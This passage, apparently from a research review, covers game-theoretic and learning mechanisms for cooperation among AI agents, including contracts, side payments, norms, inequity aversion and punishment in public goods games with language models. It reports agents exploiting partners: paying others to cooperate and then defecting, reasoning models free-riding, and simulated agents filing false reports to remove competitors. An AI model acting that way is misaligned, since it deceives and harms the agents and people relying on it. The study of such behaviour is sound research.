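A take-it-or-leave-it offer can produce an efficient but very unequal outcome. Suppose agent 1 proposes that both cooperate and that agent 2 pay it 0.9, with a heavy penalty for defecting. Agent 2 accepts because it gets 1.1, compared with 1 from mutual defection if it refused. Agent 1 gets 2.9. The proposer gains most by making the total payoff as large as possible, because it keeps almost everything above the other agent's fallback payoff. Tewolde and colleagues mention unequal welfare as the weakness of contracts that rule out inefficient outcomes.

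Even equal bargaining power may not divide the gains well. In an example from *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), two players promise to reward each other for cooperating. Without payments, one of them would receive 7 from mutual cooperation and 3 from mutual defection. Once the promised rewards are large enough to make cooperation stable, that player ends up with less than 6. It still has reason to sign because it does better than under defection, but part of its gain goes to its partner.

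Agents that can make binding promises without anyone's consent may fail to cooperate. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, analyse games in which players first announce payments that depend on what everyone does, and then play. In one of their examples, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection 0, a lone defector 4 and a lone cooperator −1. If each promises the other 2 for cooperating, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But a player can do better by instead offering the other slightly more than 1 for each act of cooperation by either of them, and then defecting. The other player then prefers to cooperate, and the defector gets almost 3.

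The comparison that matters is between cooperating together and paying the other player to cooperate while defecting oneself:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Lone defector's payoff | Price of the other's cooperation | What is left | Payoff if both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and Wilkie's first example | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Their second example | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The standard payoffs used above | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

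Jackson and Wilkie show that no stable pair of promises leads to mutual cooperation in their first example, but that one does in their second. The standard payoffs only just meet the same condition for cooperation. Whether such promises can achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on the payoffs, so Tewolde and colleagues go too far when they cite this result as showing that it is impossible.

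Side payments can also damage a game that already had a good equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes two drivers heading for each other. The best outcome is for driver 1 to swerve and driver 2 to go straight, which gives them payoffs of 1 and 2. Driver 1 can promise to pay driver 2 20 units if this happens. Driver 1 would then rather crash than swerve while driver 2 goes straight, so driver 1 will certainly go straight and driver 2 has to swerve. Driver 1 gets 2 and driver 2 gets 0, and driver 1 never has to make the promised payment.

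More players make such manoeuvres harder. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, binding promises can support any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some Nash equilibrium of the original game. A player can commit itself by promising to pay a large sum to each of two others if it breaks its word. Either recipient could try to undo the commitment by returning its own share, but neither can afford to return both shares. Two players can get the same benefit by bringing in an outsider to hold deposits, as an escrow service does.

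Geffner and colleagues solve the two-player problem by making commitment gradual. Players promise small, capped amounts over several rounds, and any player can end the process. In their example, both players get 0 in the existing equilibrium, while another outcome gives player 1 a payoff of 10 and player 2 a payoff of −3. In each of six rounds, player 1 promises player 2 an additional 1 if that outcome is played, which brings its payoffs to 4 and 3. If either player departs from the plan, both stop making promises and play the old equilibrium. The cap keeps that equilibrium intact after any single round, so one large offer can't remove the threat of returning to it. Apart from some degenerate cases, the method can reach any division of the maximum total payoff that leaves every player better off than in the old equilibrium.

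Geffner and colleagues add that players may not reach an achievable outcome, for example because they disagree about the division. Learning agents face a further difficulty because they usually have to find the outcome by trial and error.

### Why simple learners defect

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms follow a policy gradient. They estimate how the expected reward would change if the agent took some action slightly more often, and adjust its behaviour in whichever direction raises the reward. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma the calculation takes one line. If an agent cooperates with probability *p* and its partner with probability *q*, the agent's expected payoff is

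2*pq* + 3(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* − *p*

The slope of this payoff in *p* is −1 however often the partner cooperates, so the gradient always points towards defection.

Suppose two agents each start by cooperating with probability 0.5 and lower that probability by 0.1 at each step. Each step by an agent raises its own payoff by 0.1 and lowers its partner's by 0.2. After five steps both always defect, and their payoffs have fallen from 1.5 to 1, even though both algorithms worked correctly. Neural networks adjust their weights instead of the probability itself. This makes the payoff slope shallower when the agent is nearly certain of its choice, but never changes the slope's sign.

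Mechanisms can be compared by what they do to this slope.

| Mechanism | Change in behaviour | Slope of the agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperate more often | −1 |
| Weight *w* on the partner's payoff | Cooperate more often | 2*w* − 1 |
| Lone defector pays its partner *P* | Cooperate more often | *P* − 1 |
| Fine *f* for every defection | Cooperate more often | *f* − 1 |
| Mediator, where the partner delegates with probability *q* and otherwise defects | Delegate instead of defecting | *q* |
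| Repetition at 0.8, where the partner plays Trigger with probability *q* and otherwise always defects | Play Trigger instead of always defecting | 4*q* − 1 |

With summed reward, a fine of 2, or a signed contract that makes a lone defector pay 2, the slope toward cooperation is +1 whatever the partner does, so even naive learners will climb to full cooperation. With contracts, though, the agents must first learn to sign one.

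The slope for the mediator is never negative, but it is zero if the partner never delegates. If the partner delegates one time in a hundred, the slope is 0.01. An algorithm that estimates the slope from a few noisy games could easily miss it.

Repetition is the only mechanism in the table whose slope turns negative because of what the partner does. With a continuation probability of δ, playing Trigger gives a higher payoff than defecting only if the partner plays Trigger with probability above (1 − δ) ÷ δ. This threshold is two thirds at δ = 0.6, one quarter at 0.8 and one ninth at 0.9. Agents that start below it learn to defect, even though a cooperative equilibrium exists.

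### Repetition and moving targets

Real learners face a harder task than choosing between Trigger and constant defection. They have to build a strategy like Trigger from separate reactions to each situation, and retaliation is useful only after both sides have learned to respond to it.

Suppose cooperating now raises the probability that a partner cooperates in the next round by *r*. The partner's cooperation is worth 2 points, and the next round happens with probability 0.8, so the agent gives up 1 point for an expected gain of 1.6 × *r*. Leaving aside any effects on later rounds, cooperating is worthwhile only if *r* is above 0.625. Against tit-for-tat, *r* is 1. An untrained agent acts more or less at random and ignores its partner's last move, so *r* is close to 0 and the slope is again about −1. Both agents learn to defect before either has learned to retaliate. By then they rarely see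 a run of mutual cooperation, so they have little chance to learn its value.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports this collapse in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Pairs of agents that trained only against each other ended in mutual defection. Agents learned to cooperate with one another, under both learning algorithms tested, when they played half their training games against partners with fixed, randomly chosen strategies and had to work out from the moves alone whom they were facing. They collapsed into defection again when they were told at the start what kind of partner they had.

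The same equilibria were available throughout, but only agents in the mixed group had learned to adjust to their partners during a game, so each could influence what the other did next (opponent shaping is the deliberate use of this effect). Varied training partners thus produced a result that repetition alone had not, at least in this small game.

Weis and colleagues note that standard reinforcement-learning algorithms assume an environment that stays the same, but other learners keep changing it. The proofs that these algorithms converge on a good strategy therefore do not apply here.

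In the repeated game, the agents' relative learning speeds can decide whether they cooperate. Suppose agent 1 plays Trigger with probability 0.4 and agent 2 with probability 0.2, and both otherwise always defect. With a continuation probability of 0.8, Trigger does better than always defecting only if the partner plays Trigger with probability above 0.25. Agent 1 therefore starts to play Trigger less, and agent 2 starts to play it more. If both learn at the same speed, agent 2 passes 0.25 while agent 1 is still well above it, and both go on to cooperate. If agent 2 learns twenty times more slowly, agent 1 drops below 0.25 first and both end up defecting. The payoffs and starting strategies are the same in both cases, so an analysis of equilibria would not distinguish them.

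### Norms as a way of choosing an equilibrium

Agents can use a norm to predict which of several equilibria the others will follow. Economists call this equilibrium selection.

The thresholds above show how confident a norm must make agents that their partners will cooperate. In Skyrms's stag hunt, an agent must be more than 75 per cent sure that its partner will hunt stag. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.8, it need only be more than 25 per cent sure that its partner plays Trigger rather than constant defection. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no degree of confidence makes cooperation the better choice. A norm is therefore best seen as a complement to repetition, mediators and contracts, which create good equilibria but do not lead agents to them.

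Such guidance is more necessary in repeated games because, as the folk theorem shows, they can have many equilibria. For example, agent 1 may follow an arrangement that lets it defect every third round, while agent 2 expects cooperation in every round. Either arrangement could be stable if both agents followed it. But when agent 1 defects in round three, believing it is entitled to, agent 2 treats the defection as cheating, and they retaliate against each other for the rest of the game. Both would have done better with a simple shared rule, even a slightly unfair one.

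Geffner and colleagues propose a rule of this kind for dividing the gains from side payments. Unless players explicitly agree on something else, they split the surplus equally or in proportion to what each would have earned anyway. The researchers are fairly optimistic that players with aligned incentives will avoid inefficient outcomes, perhaps because each player asks what would be best for the group or expects the others to reason as it does. This may be too optimistic for current language models, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly missed the better equilibrium in the stag hunt.

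Norms can also settle who punishes. In the seven-player game, deterring a complete free rider takes six tokens, so a rule that each of the other six members spends exactly one provides just enough. A member that keeps its token saves 1 but leaves free-riding profitable, and it stands to lose 4.6 tokens in every later round in which the free-riding continues. Following the rule can therefore be in each member's own interest if the game is likely to go on. Without the rule, two members may both spend too much, or all six may wait for the others. But one agent that misreads the rule is enough to make the deterrent fail.

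Experiments are needed to measure how often agents misread a rule and how likely they are to cooperate at the start. The calculations above take the partner's initial probability of cooperating as given. For a language model, that probability depends on its training text, later training and instructions, and no theorem gives its value. The proofs also assume that agents recognise a good contract or mediator and approve only that one, whereas real models draft different proposals. Tewolde and colleagues had their models vote to select a single proposal, because offering several similar contracts at once would have created a new coordination problem. Even so, mechanisms that are equally capable in their theorem recovered between 23 and 80 per cent of the gains from cooperation when language models used them.

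## Simulations with small reinforcement-learning agents

From about 2017, researchers, many of them at the AI company DeepMind, tested these mechanisms on small neural networks that learn by trial and error inside simple video games. Each agent sees a patch of coloured pixels and can step, turn or fire a beam at its neighbours. Its network starts with random weights, so in a game with apples, it has to discover that they are worth eating before it can learn to leave some for later. Cooperating in such a game takes a long series of moves, rather than the single choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers can also change one part of an agent's reward, or one rule of the game, and retrain the whole population from scratch.

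*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes two of these games that recur. In Cleanup, a public goods game, five agents earn a point for every apple they eat. Apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, so a patch picked bare never recovers. At each step, an empty spot has a 5 per cent chance of regrowing an apple if three or more apples are close by, and a 0.5 per cent chance if there is only one. In both games an agent can fine another by hitting it with the beam, which takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the punisher.

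Selfish agents do badly. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of them in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. At first, the agents fired so often that their scores were negative. They soon learned to stop firing, which raised their scores, but never learned to clean reliably. In Cleanup, their combined score settled at about −10, while the best populations in the study averaged more than 1,900.

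### Learning a norm from other agents' punishments

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, designed agents that keep punishing and come to agree on what to punish. Their design, the Classifier Norm Model, relies on a public record that every agent can read in full. Whenever an agent has another within range of its punishment beam, the record stores what the agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval.

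Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a separate neural network that estimates from a single image the probability that the group would punish the agent shown. The researchers never specify which conduct is wrong. If agents have mostly fired at grey neighbours, the classifiers learn to predict punishment for grey agents.

The estimate then changes what an agent earns for firing:

inner reward for firing = +α if the estimate is at least 0.5, −β if it is lower

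An agent that doesn't fire gets no inner reward. In one game the bonus α was 0.2, the penalty β was 0.4, and a berry was worth 1 or 2 points. Because the penalty is twice the bonus, firing at everyone would bring a net inner reward only if the group disapproved of more than two thirds of the targets. The bonus reduces second-order free-riding among the agents, since each now gains by punishing as the group does, but not among their owners, who lose the time their agents spend punishing and could leave the inner reward out. Vinitsky and colleagues compared groups in which every agent had the inner reward with groups in which none did, so their results don't show how a mixed group would fare.

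The design produces a bandwagon effect. If, early in training, agents happen to fire slightly more often at neighbours who plant green berries than at those who plant red ones, the classifiers learn this pattern. Agents then earn the bonus for hitting green planters, which adds more such cases to the record. Planting green now lowers an agent's reward, so agents switch to red.

Both test games reward agents for agreeing on one kind of work. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share 384 berry sites in three colours and can replant any site in another colour. Each colour grows at a rate proportional to how common it is, so a single-colour field produces about three times as many berries as an evenly mixed one. Half the agents get double points for red berries and the other half for green, and planting takes time agents could spend eating. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds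 of pollution, in which clearing both equally is no better than clearing neither. In both games, an agent takes on the colour of its latest work and can turn grey if it only eats, so free riders are easy to spot.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. With the model, the most common colour came to fill more than half of the berry field on average, and total returns rose in both games even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. Agents with the model fired about as often as those without it in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gains came from a change in whom they punished.

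The researchers then changed the design one part at a time, using the cleaning game. They had frozen the classifiers partway through training in the main experiments. When the classifiers kept learning instead, returns rose sharply early on and then declined. One likely reason is that once nobody breaks the rule, the record contains no new examples of punishment to train on, and the classifier may forget the rule. When each agent could learn only from punishments it saw itself, returns were still higher than those of ordinary learners but lower than with the public record. Setting the bonus and the penalty equal, at 0.9 each, lowered returns only slightly.

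### Arbitrary norms and pointless rules

Nothing in the model steers a group towards a good norm. In some runs of the berry game, the agents settled on blue, which none of them prefers. The growth rules allow a rough estimate of the loss. If all agents eat equally, a berry is worth 1.5 points on average in an all-red field and 1 point in an all-blue one, so the group earns a third less with blue. An all-blue field still yields about twice as much as an evenly mixed one, so the arbitrary norm is much better than none. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in other games the agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms.

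Puelma Touzel (2026) has since supplied some theory for such simulations in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*. He treats a norm as a reaction to a shared signal, like a traffic light, from which an agent learns both what to do and what to expect of the other. Suppose two drivers meet at a junction. If both stop, each gets 3 points. If only one stops, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both go, they crash and get 0. A signal sometimes shows "stop" to both drivers and otherwise shows "stop" to one and "go" to the other. A driver who sees "stop" will obey only if the other is likely enough to be going, so the signal can stop both drivers at most a third of the time. At that limit, each driver averages about 2.67 points, compared with 2 if they choose independently in the game's symmetric equilibrium.

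Drivers need no punishment here because ignoring the signal risks a crash. But the norm weakens as the temptation to go alone grows. If the payoff for going alone is 4.5, the signal can stop both drivers only a quarter of the time. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no signal is enough, so a norm needs sanctions.

Agents have to learn how to use sanctions. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, placed eight agents in a field of berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, an agent got only 1 point for each further berry. In some populations, the game also marked any agent that ate a poisonous berry, and only the other agents could see the mark. Hitting a marked agent took 35 points from it and earned the punisher 15, whereas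 a punisher that hit an unmarked agent lost 20.

The agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry without a rule, because too much happened between eating it and its effect. They did learn once there was a rule against eating it, because a penalty worth almost nine berries soon followed the offence. Köster and colleagues then gave other populations a second rule, against eating a harmless berry. This raised the group's total reward further, even though every punishment reduced that total by a net 20 points.

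The pointless rule helps because agents have to become good at chasing and hitting offenders before anyone has reason to comply, and it gives them more offenders to practise on. The skill of punishing carries over from one rule to another, but agents have to learn to comply with each rule separately. To check this, the researchers took single agents out of training and put each in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Agents trained with the pointless rule attacked the marked agent sooner and avoided the poison better. Their groups' advantage in total reward was statistically clear only in the middle of training, so the rule sped up learning but did not make cooperation permanently more stable.

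An earlier paper, *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), gives another reason why pointless rules might help. Agents can judge how well a group enforces its important rules by watching whether its members enforce the pointless ones. The paper proves that groups with more pointless rules achieve higher payoffs if those rules don't directly reduce payoffs. In Köster and colleagues' simulation they did, but for a time the benefit of practice in punishing outweighed the reduction.

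### Building other agents' rewards into an agent's own

Hughes and colleagues took a different approach and made agents dislike inequality. Their formula, which comes from behavioural economics, is:

perceived reward = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

Both terms are averages over all the other agents. The α term, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, counts zero for any agent who is not ahead, and the β term, which they compare to guilt, counts zero for any agent who is not behind.

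A guilt weight β above one third turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A lone defector earns 3 points, 3 more than its partner, so its perceived reward is 3 − 3β, which is less than the 2 points from mutual cooperation. Defecting is still the better response to a defector.

Envy works by making agents willing to punish. Suppose one of five agents is 10 points ahead of the other four, who are level, and the envy weight α is 5. Each of the four loses 5 × 10 ÷ 4 = 12.5 points to envy. If one of them fines the leader, it gives up 1 point and falls a point behind its three peers, for a total loss of 4.75, but it no longer loses the 12.5. Punishing therefore leaves it better off even if the game ends immediately.

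Agents in a video game earn points at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which old rewards gradually fade. A small weight on guilt can then add up, because the penalty recurs over many steps. If rewards fade by 5 per cent a step and β is 0.05, an agent that eats one apple while the others eat nothing incurs a total guilt penalty of about 1 point, the value of the apple.

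Groups of five guilty agents solved Cleanup, with two of them doing most of the cleaning. Envy didn't help there, because fining an agent doesn't teach it to clean. In Harvest, where agents only have to hold back, a single envious agent could stop the other four from overharvesting, but the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the inner reward, which suggests that envy and guilt helped by immediately penalizing behavior whose damage appears much later. Guilt also worked only when a large share of the population had it, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are quite exploitable.

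McKee and colleagues made the preferred division of rewards adjustable. Their agents have a social value orientation, a term from psychology for how a person weighs their own gains against other people's. They express it as an angle:

angle = arctan(average reward of the others ÷ own reward)

perceived reward = own reward − *w* × |target angle − actual angle|

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if all get the same and 90° if the others get everything. In the prisoner's dilemma, if *w* is large enough, an agent with a target of 45° cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, while an agent with a target of 90° cooperates with both, so defectors can exploit it.

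McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. The agents in a population either all had the same target or had targets spread around an average. An equality score of 1 means that every agent earned the same.

| Population | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality |
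|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | −10 | 0.16 | 588 | 0.90 |
| All 45° | 1 | 0.54 | 666 | 0.97 |
| All 90° | 564 | 0.41 | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,939 | 0.87 | 1,168 | 0.76 |

Uniform altruists produced a lot but divided it unevenly. All of them had a reason to leave the apples to others, so most did the work and a few specialised in eating. Mixed populations shared more evenly, which McKee and colleagues attribute to their diversity. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because no uniform population had a target of 75°. The only average target they tested in both uniform and mixed populations was 45°. At that average, mixed populations scored 764 against 666 for uniform ones in HarvestPatch and 6 against 1 in Cleanup, and both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

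Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended the work to more kinds of dilemma and found that training an agent against such varied partners helps it cope with unfamiliar ones in some situations. The 2026 experiments by Weis and colleagues, described above, produced a stronger result, with varied partners leading even selfish agents to cooperate. Summed reward has also been applied to language models, where Piche and colleagues found the same openness to exploitation that Hughes and colleagues saw in guilty agents.

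### Paying others to cooperate

An agent can also reward others for changing their behaviour, without changing its own goals. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows why this is difficult, using a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while another agent pulls a lever, and the puller loses 1 point. The obvious solution is to give the puller 2 points. Ordinary learners that could give such rewards found this solution only sometimes, because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after many rounds of learning, and by then the giver cannot connect the two.

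Yang and colleagues' agents therefore calculate how a payment will affect the recipient's learning. The recipient maximises

total reward = reward from the game + payments from other agents

and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. The agents play again, and the payer adjusts its payments to increase

own reward from the game after the recipient has learned − cost of the payments

This is opponent shaping through payments. In Escape Room, pairs came close to the best possible total of 9 points. In a small version of Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning, while the other ate nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their total approached that of a system trained centrally on joint reward.

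Two paying agents also learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. When one of them met an ordinary learner, it paid the learner to cooperate and then defected, so the pair earned about 3 points instead of 4 on the payoff scale used above. The same manoeuvre is central to Jackson and Wilkie's analysis of voluntary payments. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no safeguard against such exploitation, and the agents that receive payments cannot refuse them.

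Simpler gifts have a more temporary effect. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let ten agents in a version of Harvest give points to whoever stood in front of them. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver lost what it gave:

reward = points from apples + gifts received − gifts given

Under two other rules, gifts came out of a separate budget and did not reduce the giver's own reward. Only the zero-sum groups avoided a long collapse in the middle of training, when the other groups stripped the field bare. By the end, all the groups had reached about the same returns, and hardly any agents were still giving.

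Lupu and Precup attribute much of the benefit to points that agents gave away by mistake early in training, when they acted at random. In this game the beam removes its target for 25 steps, so agents learned to remove others before losing points to them. By the time the apples ran short, they aimed well enough to keep the number of harvesters down. As with the pointless rule, gifting gave agents early practice in using a sanction. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) builds on this temporary role by using gifts during training to steer selfish agents towards the better of two equilibria.

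Contracts avoid the problem of a payer that defects, because they can bind both sides before either acts. Haupt and colleagues, whose theorem on contracts appears above, also tested them on reinforcement-learning agents, in one-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution control and shared resource use. They had to adapt the training method so that the agents would explore the available contracts.

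### Public rewards or public punishments

The mechanisms differ sharply in what agents have to know about one another.

| Mechanism | What an agent observes about others | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier Norm Model | Who punished whom, and what the punisher saw | The group may settle on a poor norm |
| Inequity aversion | Every agent's recent rewards | Heavy fines, or exploitation of guilty agents |
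| Social value orientation | The rewards of everyone in the group | A few agents may take most of the reward |
| Learned payments | Others' views, actions and rewards | The payer can exploit the recipient |
| Zero-sum gifts | Only what is in its field of view | Agents stop giving |

Vinitsky and colleagues give several reasons for not making rewards public. A company may regard its agent's reward as a trade secret, may have built it from private user data, or may want to change it without disturbing everyone else's agents. People cannot publish their rewards, but they can honk or leave a one-star review, so a record of sanctions can include people. Owners could also easily fake published rewards. In a group of guilty agents, an owner could understate its agent's earnings and let the others do the cleaning.

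A public record of sanctions has drawbacks. It has to include what the punisher saw, which for cars would mean video of other road users. It also treats every punishment as justified. Ye and Steinhardt's simulated agents filed false reports to remove competitors, and a classifier trained on such reports would learn to expect punishment for innocent conduct. Public sanctions are thus more practical for agents from competing companies, provided somebody checks them. Within a single company, which can see all its agents' rewards, reward sharing avoids the losses from punishment, at least in games like Cleanup, where guilt alone was enough to sustain cooperation.

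### From blank networks to language models

Such simulations are strong evidence about cause and effect. When Hughes and colleagues delayed an inner reward and changed nothing else, cooperation collapsed. The simulations are weaker evidence about language models, which start with a great deal of prior knowledge. Köster and colleagues' agents needed a pointless rule to practice punishment on, because they had to learn from scratch how to chase and hit an offender. A language model that can report an offender in one sentence needs less practice. It can also read a rule, argue about it or lie about having followed it, none of which the small agents could do.

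Offences were also unusually easy to see in these games, because free riders turned grey or agents that ate a forbidden berry were marked. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier depends on such a visible cue, which is absent when an agent takes payment and delivers shoddy work.

Later research puts more emphasis on communication and prior knowledge. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) surveys some of this work, including a finding by Tzeng and colleagues that telling or hinting enforces norms faster than sanctions alone. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) removes one part at a time from societies of language-model agents, first social learning, through which information about behaviour spreads, and then social selection, through which agents choose partners by reputation. It does this because similar behaviour can result from different processes, and a population of language models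 may look as if it has developed a norm when each model is only repeating what it learned in training.

*NormGym* (2026) addresses the same problem by inventing norms. A newcomer enters a grid world whose inhabitants follow a hidden rule, and must infer the rule from their behaviour and from public sanctions while doing its own task. The 50 rules cover where agents may go, how and when they may act, how they coordinate and how they divide things up. The rules are specific to each simulated community, so a newcomer cannot rely on customs it already knows.

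## Experiments on language-model agents: punishment by peers and norms set by the group

Language models can punish without first learning how, but they still have to decide whether punishing is worth what they give up to do it. Most researchers who study this keep the models' weights fixed, so the models adapt only to the record of earlier rounds in their prompts.

### A choice between two groups

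Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their seven-agent public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined either the group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. Each group had its own common pool. The agents could not talk to each other, and the prompt gave them no goal. They saw their own last five rounds in detail and everyone else's choices under shuffled names. The design follows a 2006 experiment on people by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, the source of the human figures below. A free rider is an agent that contributes at most 5 of its 20 tokens.

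| Agents | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | – | 1.66 | – |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
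| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| **o3-mini, medium** | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| **o3-mini, low** | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Llama contributed as much as people did, and both ended up almost entirely in the group with sanctions. But people gave about five punishments for every three rewards, while Llama gave about 17 rewards for each punishment. Every model rewarded more often than it punished.

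The payoffs give an idea of how much punishment reduced earnings. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the agents' total. A token spent on reward only moves from one agent to another, but each token spent on punishment destroys four in total, one from the punisher and three from the target. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini contributed enough to earn 47.5 tokens a round if nobody punished, but it earned 37, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed anything. GPT-4o almost never punished and earned the most, although it contributed five tokens fewer than Llama.

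The experiment does not isolate the effect of sanctions because agents chose their own group, and cooperative agents may have preferred the group with sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cut the damage done by a punishment token from 3 to 1 and separately tripled its price, in one extra run each. Llama contributed 18.8 and 18.5 tokens in these runs, about the same as before, so the threat of punishment was probably not what kept it contributing.

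### Whether reasoning models free-ride

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, tend to free-ride where traditional models cooperate. In the table, every reasoning model contributed less than every traditional one. When o1-mini chose the group without sanctions, its explanation was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

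The comparison is limited, though, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and three of the five are settings of a single model. Two of those settings rarely free-rode and gave about half their tokens each round. The researchers could afford only one run each of o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting. Reasoning models also differ from traditional ones in other parts of their training, which could explain some of the difference in results.

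*The Memory Curse* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test because it runs the same model with and without reasoning. In a public goods game with payoffs from 1.00 to 1.50, GPT-OSS-120B, when it could see the last ten rounds, earned 1.26 without reasoning and 1.12 with it. Reasoning thus made that model somewhat less cooperative but did not change Llama-3.3-70B, which earned 1.50 either way.

Traditional models can fail just as badly in a different set-up. GPT-4o never free-rode in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, but in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), it and o1-preview did not cooperate at all in a public goods game with punishment. Both cooperated fully once they could exchange messages.

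The models they tested date from 2024, apart from o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the exact experiment on later models. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tests Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in public goods games, but does not establish which cooperation mechanisms work on them. In *CoopEval*, 2025 models almost always defected in one-shot games, which fits the claim about reasoning, but those models were instructed to maximise their own points. It is fairly safe to say that the o1 models often free-ride, but the evidence does not show that reasoning models in general do.

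### Whether punishment raises contributions

To measure the effect of punishment, Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the same game with and without it on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model family from 2024. Four agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and each contributed token returned 0.4 to every agent. Adding punishment lowered the agents' final-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens, whereas it raises people's by about 12 tokens in this game.

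The Qwen agents often punished the wrong targets. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. People sometimes do this too, usually when free riders take revenge on those who punished them. Revenge can't explain it here, because at two of these three sizes the agents already targeted high contributors in the first round. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors, and even then contributions did not rise.

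*Bias Cascade* (2026) reports the opposite result. In one of its runs, contributions without punishment fell from 46 per cent of the endowment to nothing over five rounds. With punishment available, they rose from 49 to 56 per cent and stayed there even though the agents punished only at the beginning, which is how deterrence should work. Final-round contributions were higher with punishment in every repetition. Whether deterrence works on language models seems to depend on the model and on whether its punishments hit free riders.

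Punishment did worse in a larger simulation. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 produced and bartered goods for 200 rounds. When agents could spend 1 point to take 3 from another, honest traders earned an average of 685 points each, the lowest of the eight conditions tested. They averaged 1,209 when agents could only talk.

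Ng and Shen blame second-order free-riding. That would explain why sanctions did not help, but not why they did harm. If nobody had punished, the market should have done about as well as it did with talk alone. But after 50 rounds, before the researchers had added any saboteurs, it had scored 189 points with sanctions and 318 with talk alone. The agents probably did punish, at a loss to everyone, but the gap could also be partly chance, because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once.

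*Internal vs. External* (2026) describes 30 runs in which language-model agents discussed what rules their society should have. They proposed many penalties, but always ones that an overseer or the simulation itself would impose. None proposed that an agent should accept a loss to punish another, though an automated search over possible rules did produce such a rule. A central enforcer would avoid second-order free-riding, in which agents leave the punishing to others, but it might have to act on false reports.

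### Punishment cascades and repair

Punishment can also set off more punishment. Suppose two agents in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game each spend five tokens a round punishing the other. This destroys 40 tokens a round. Full cooperation gains the seven agents only 84 tokens a round in total, so two such pairs would wipe out nearly all of the gain.

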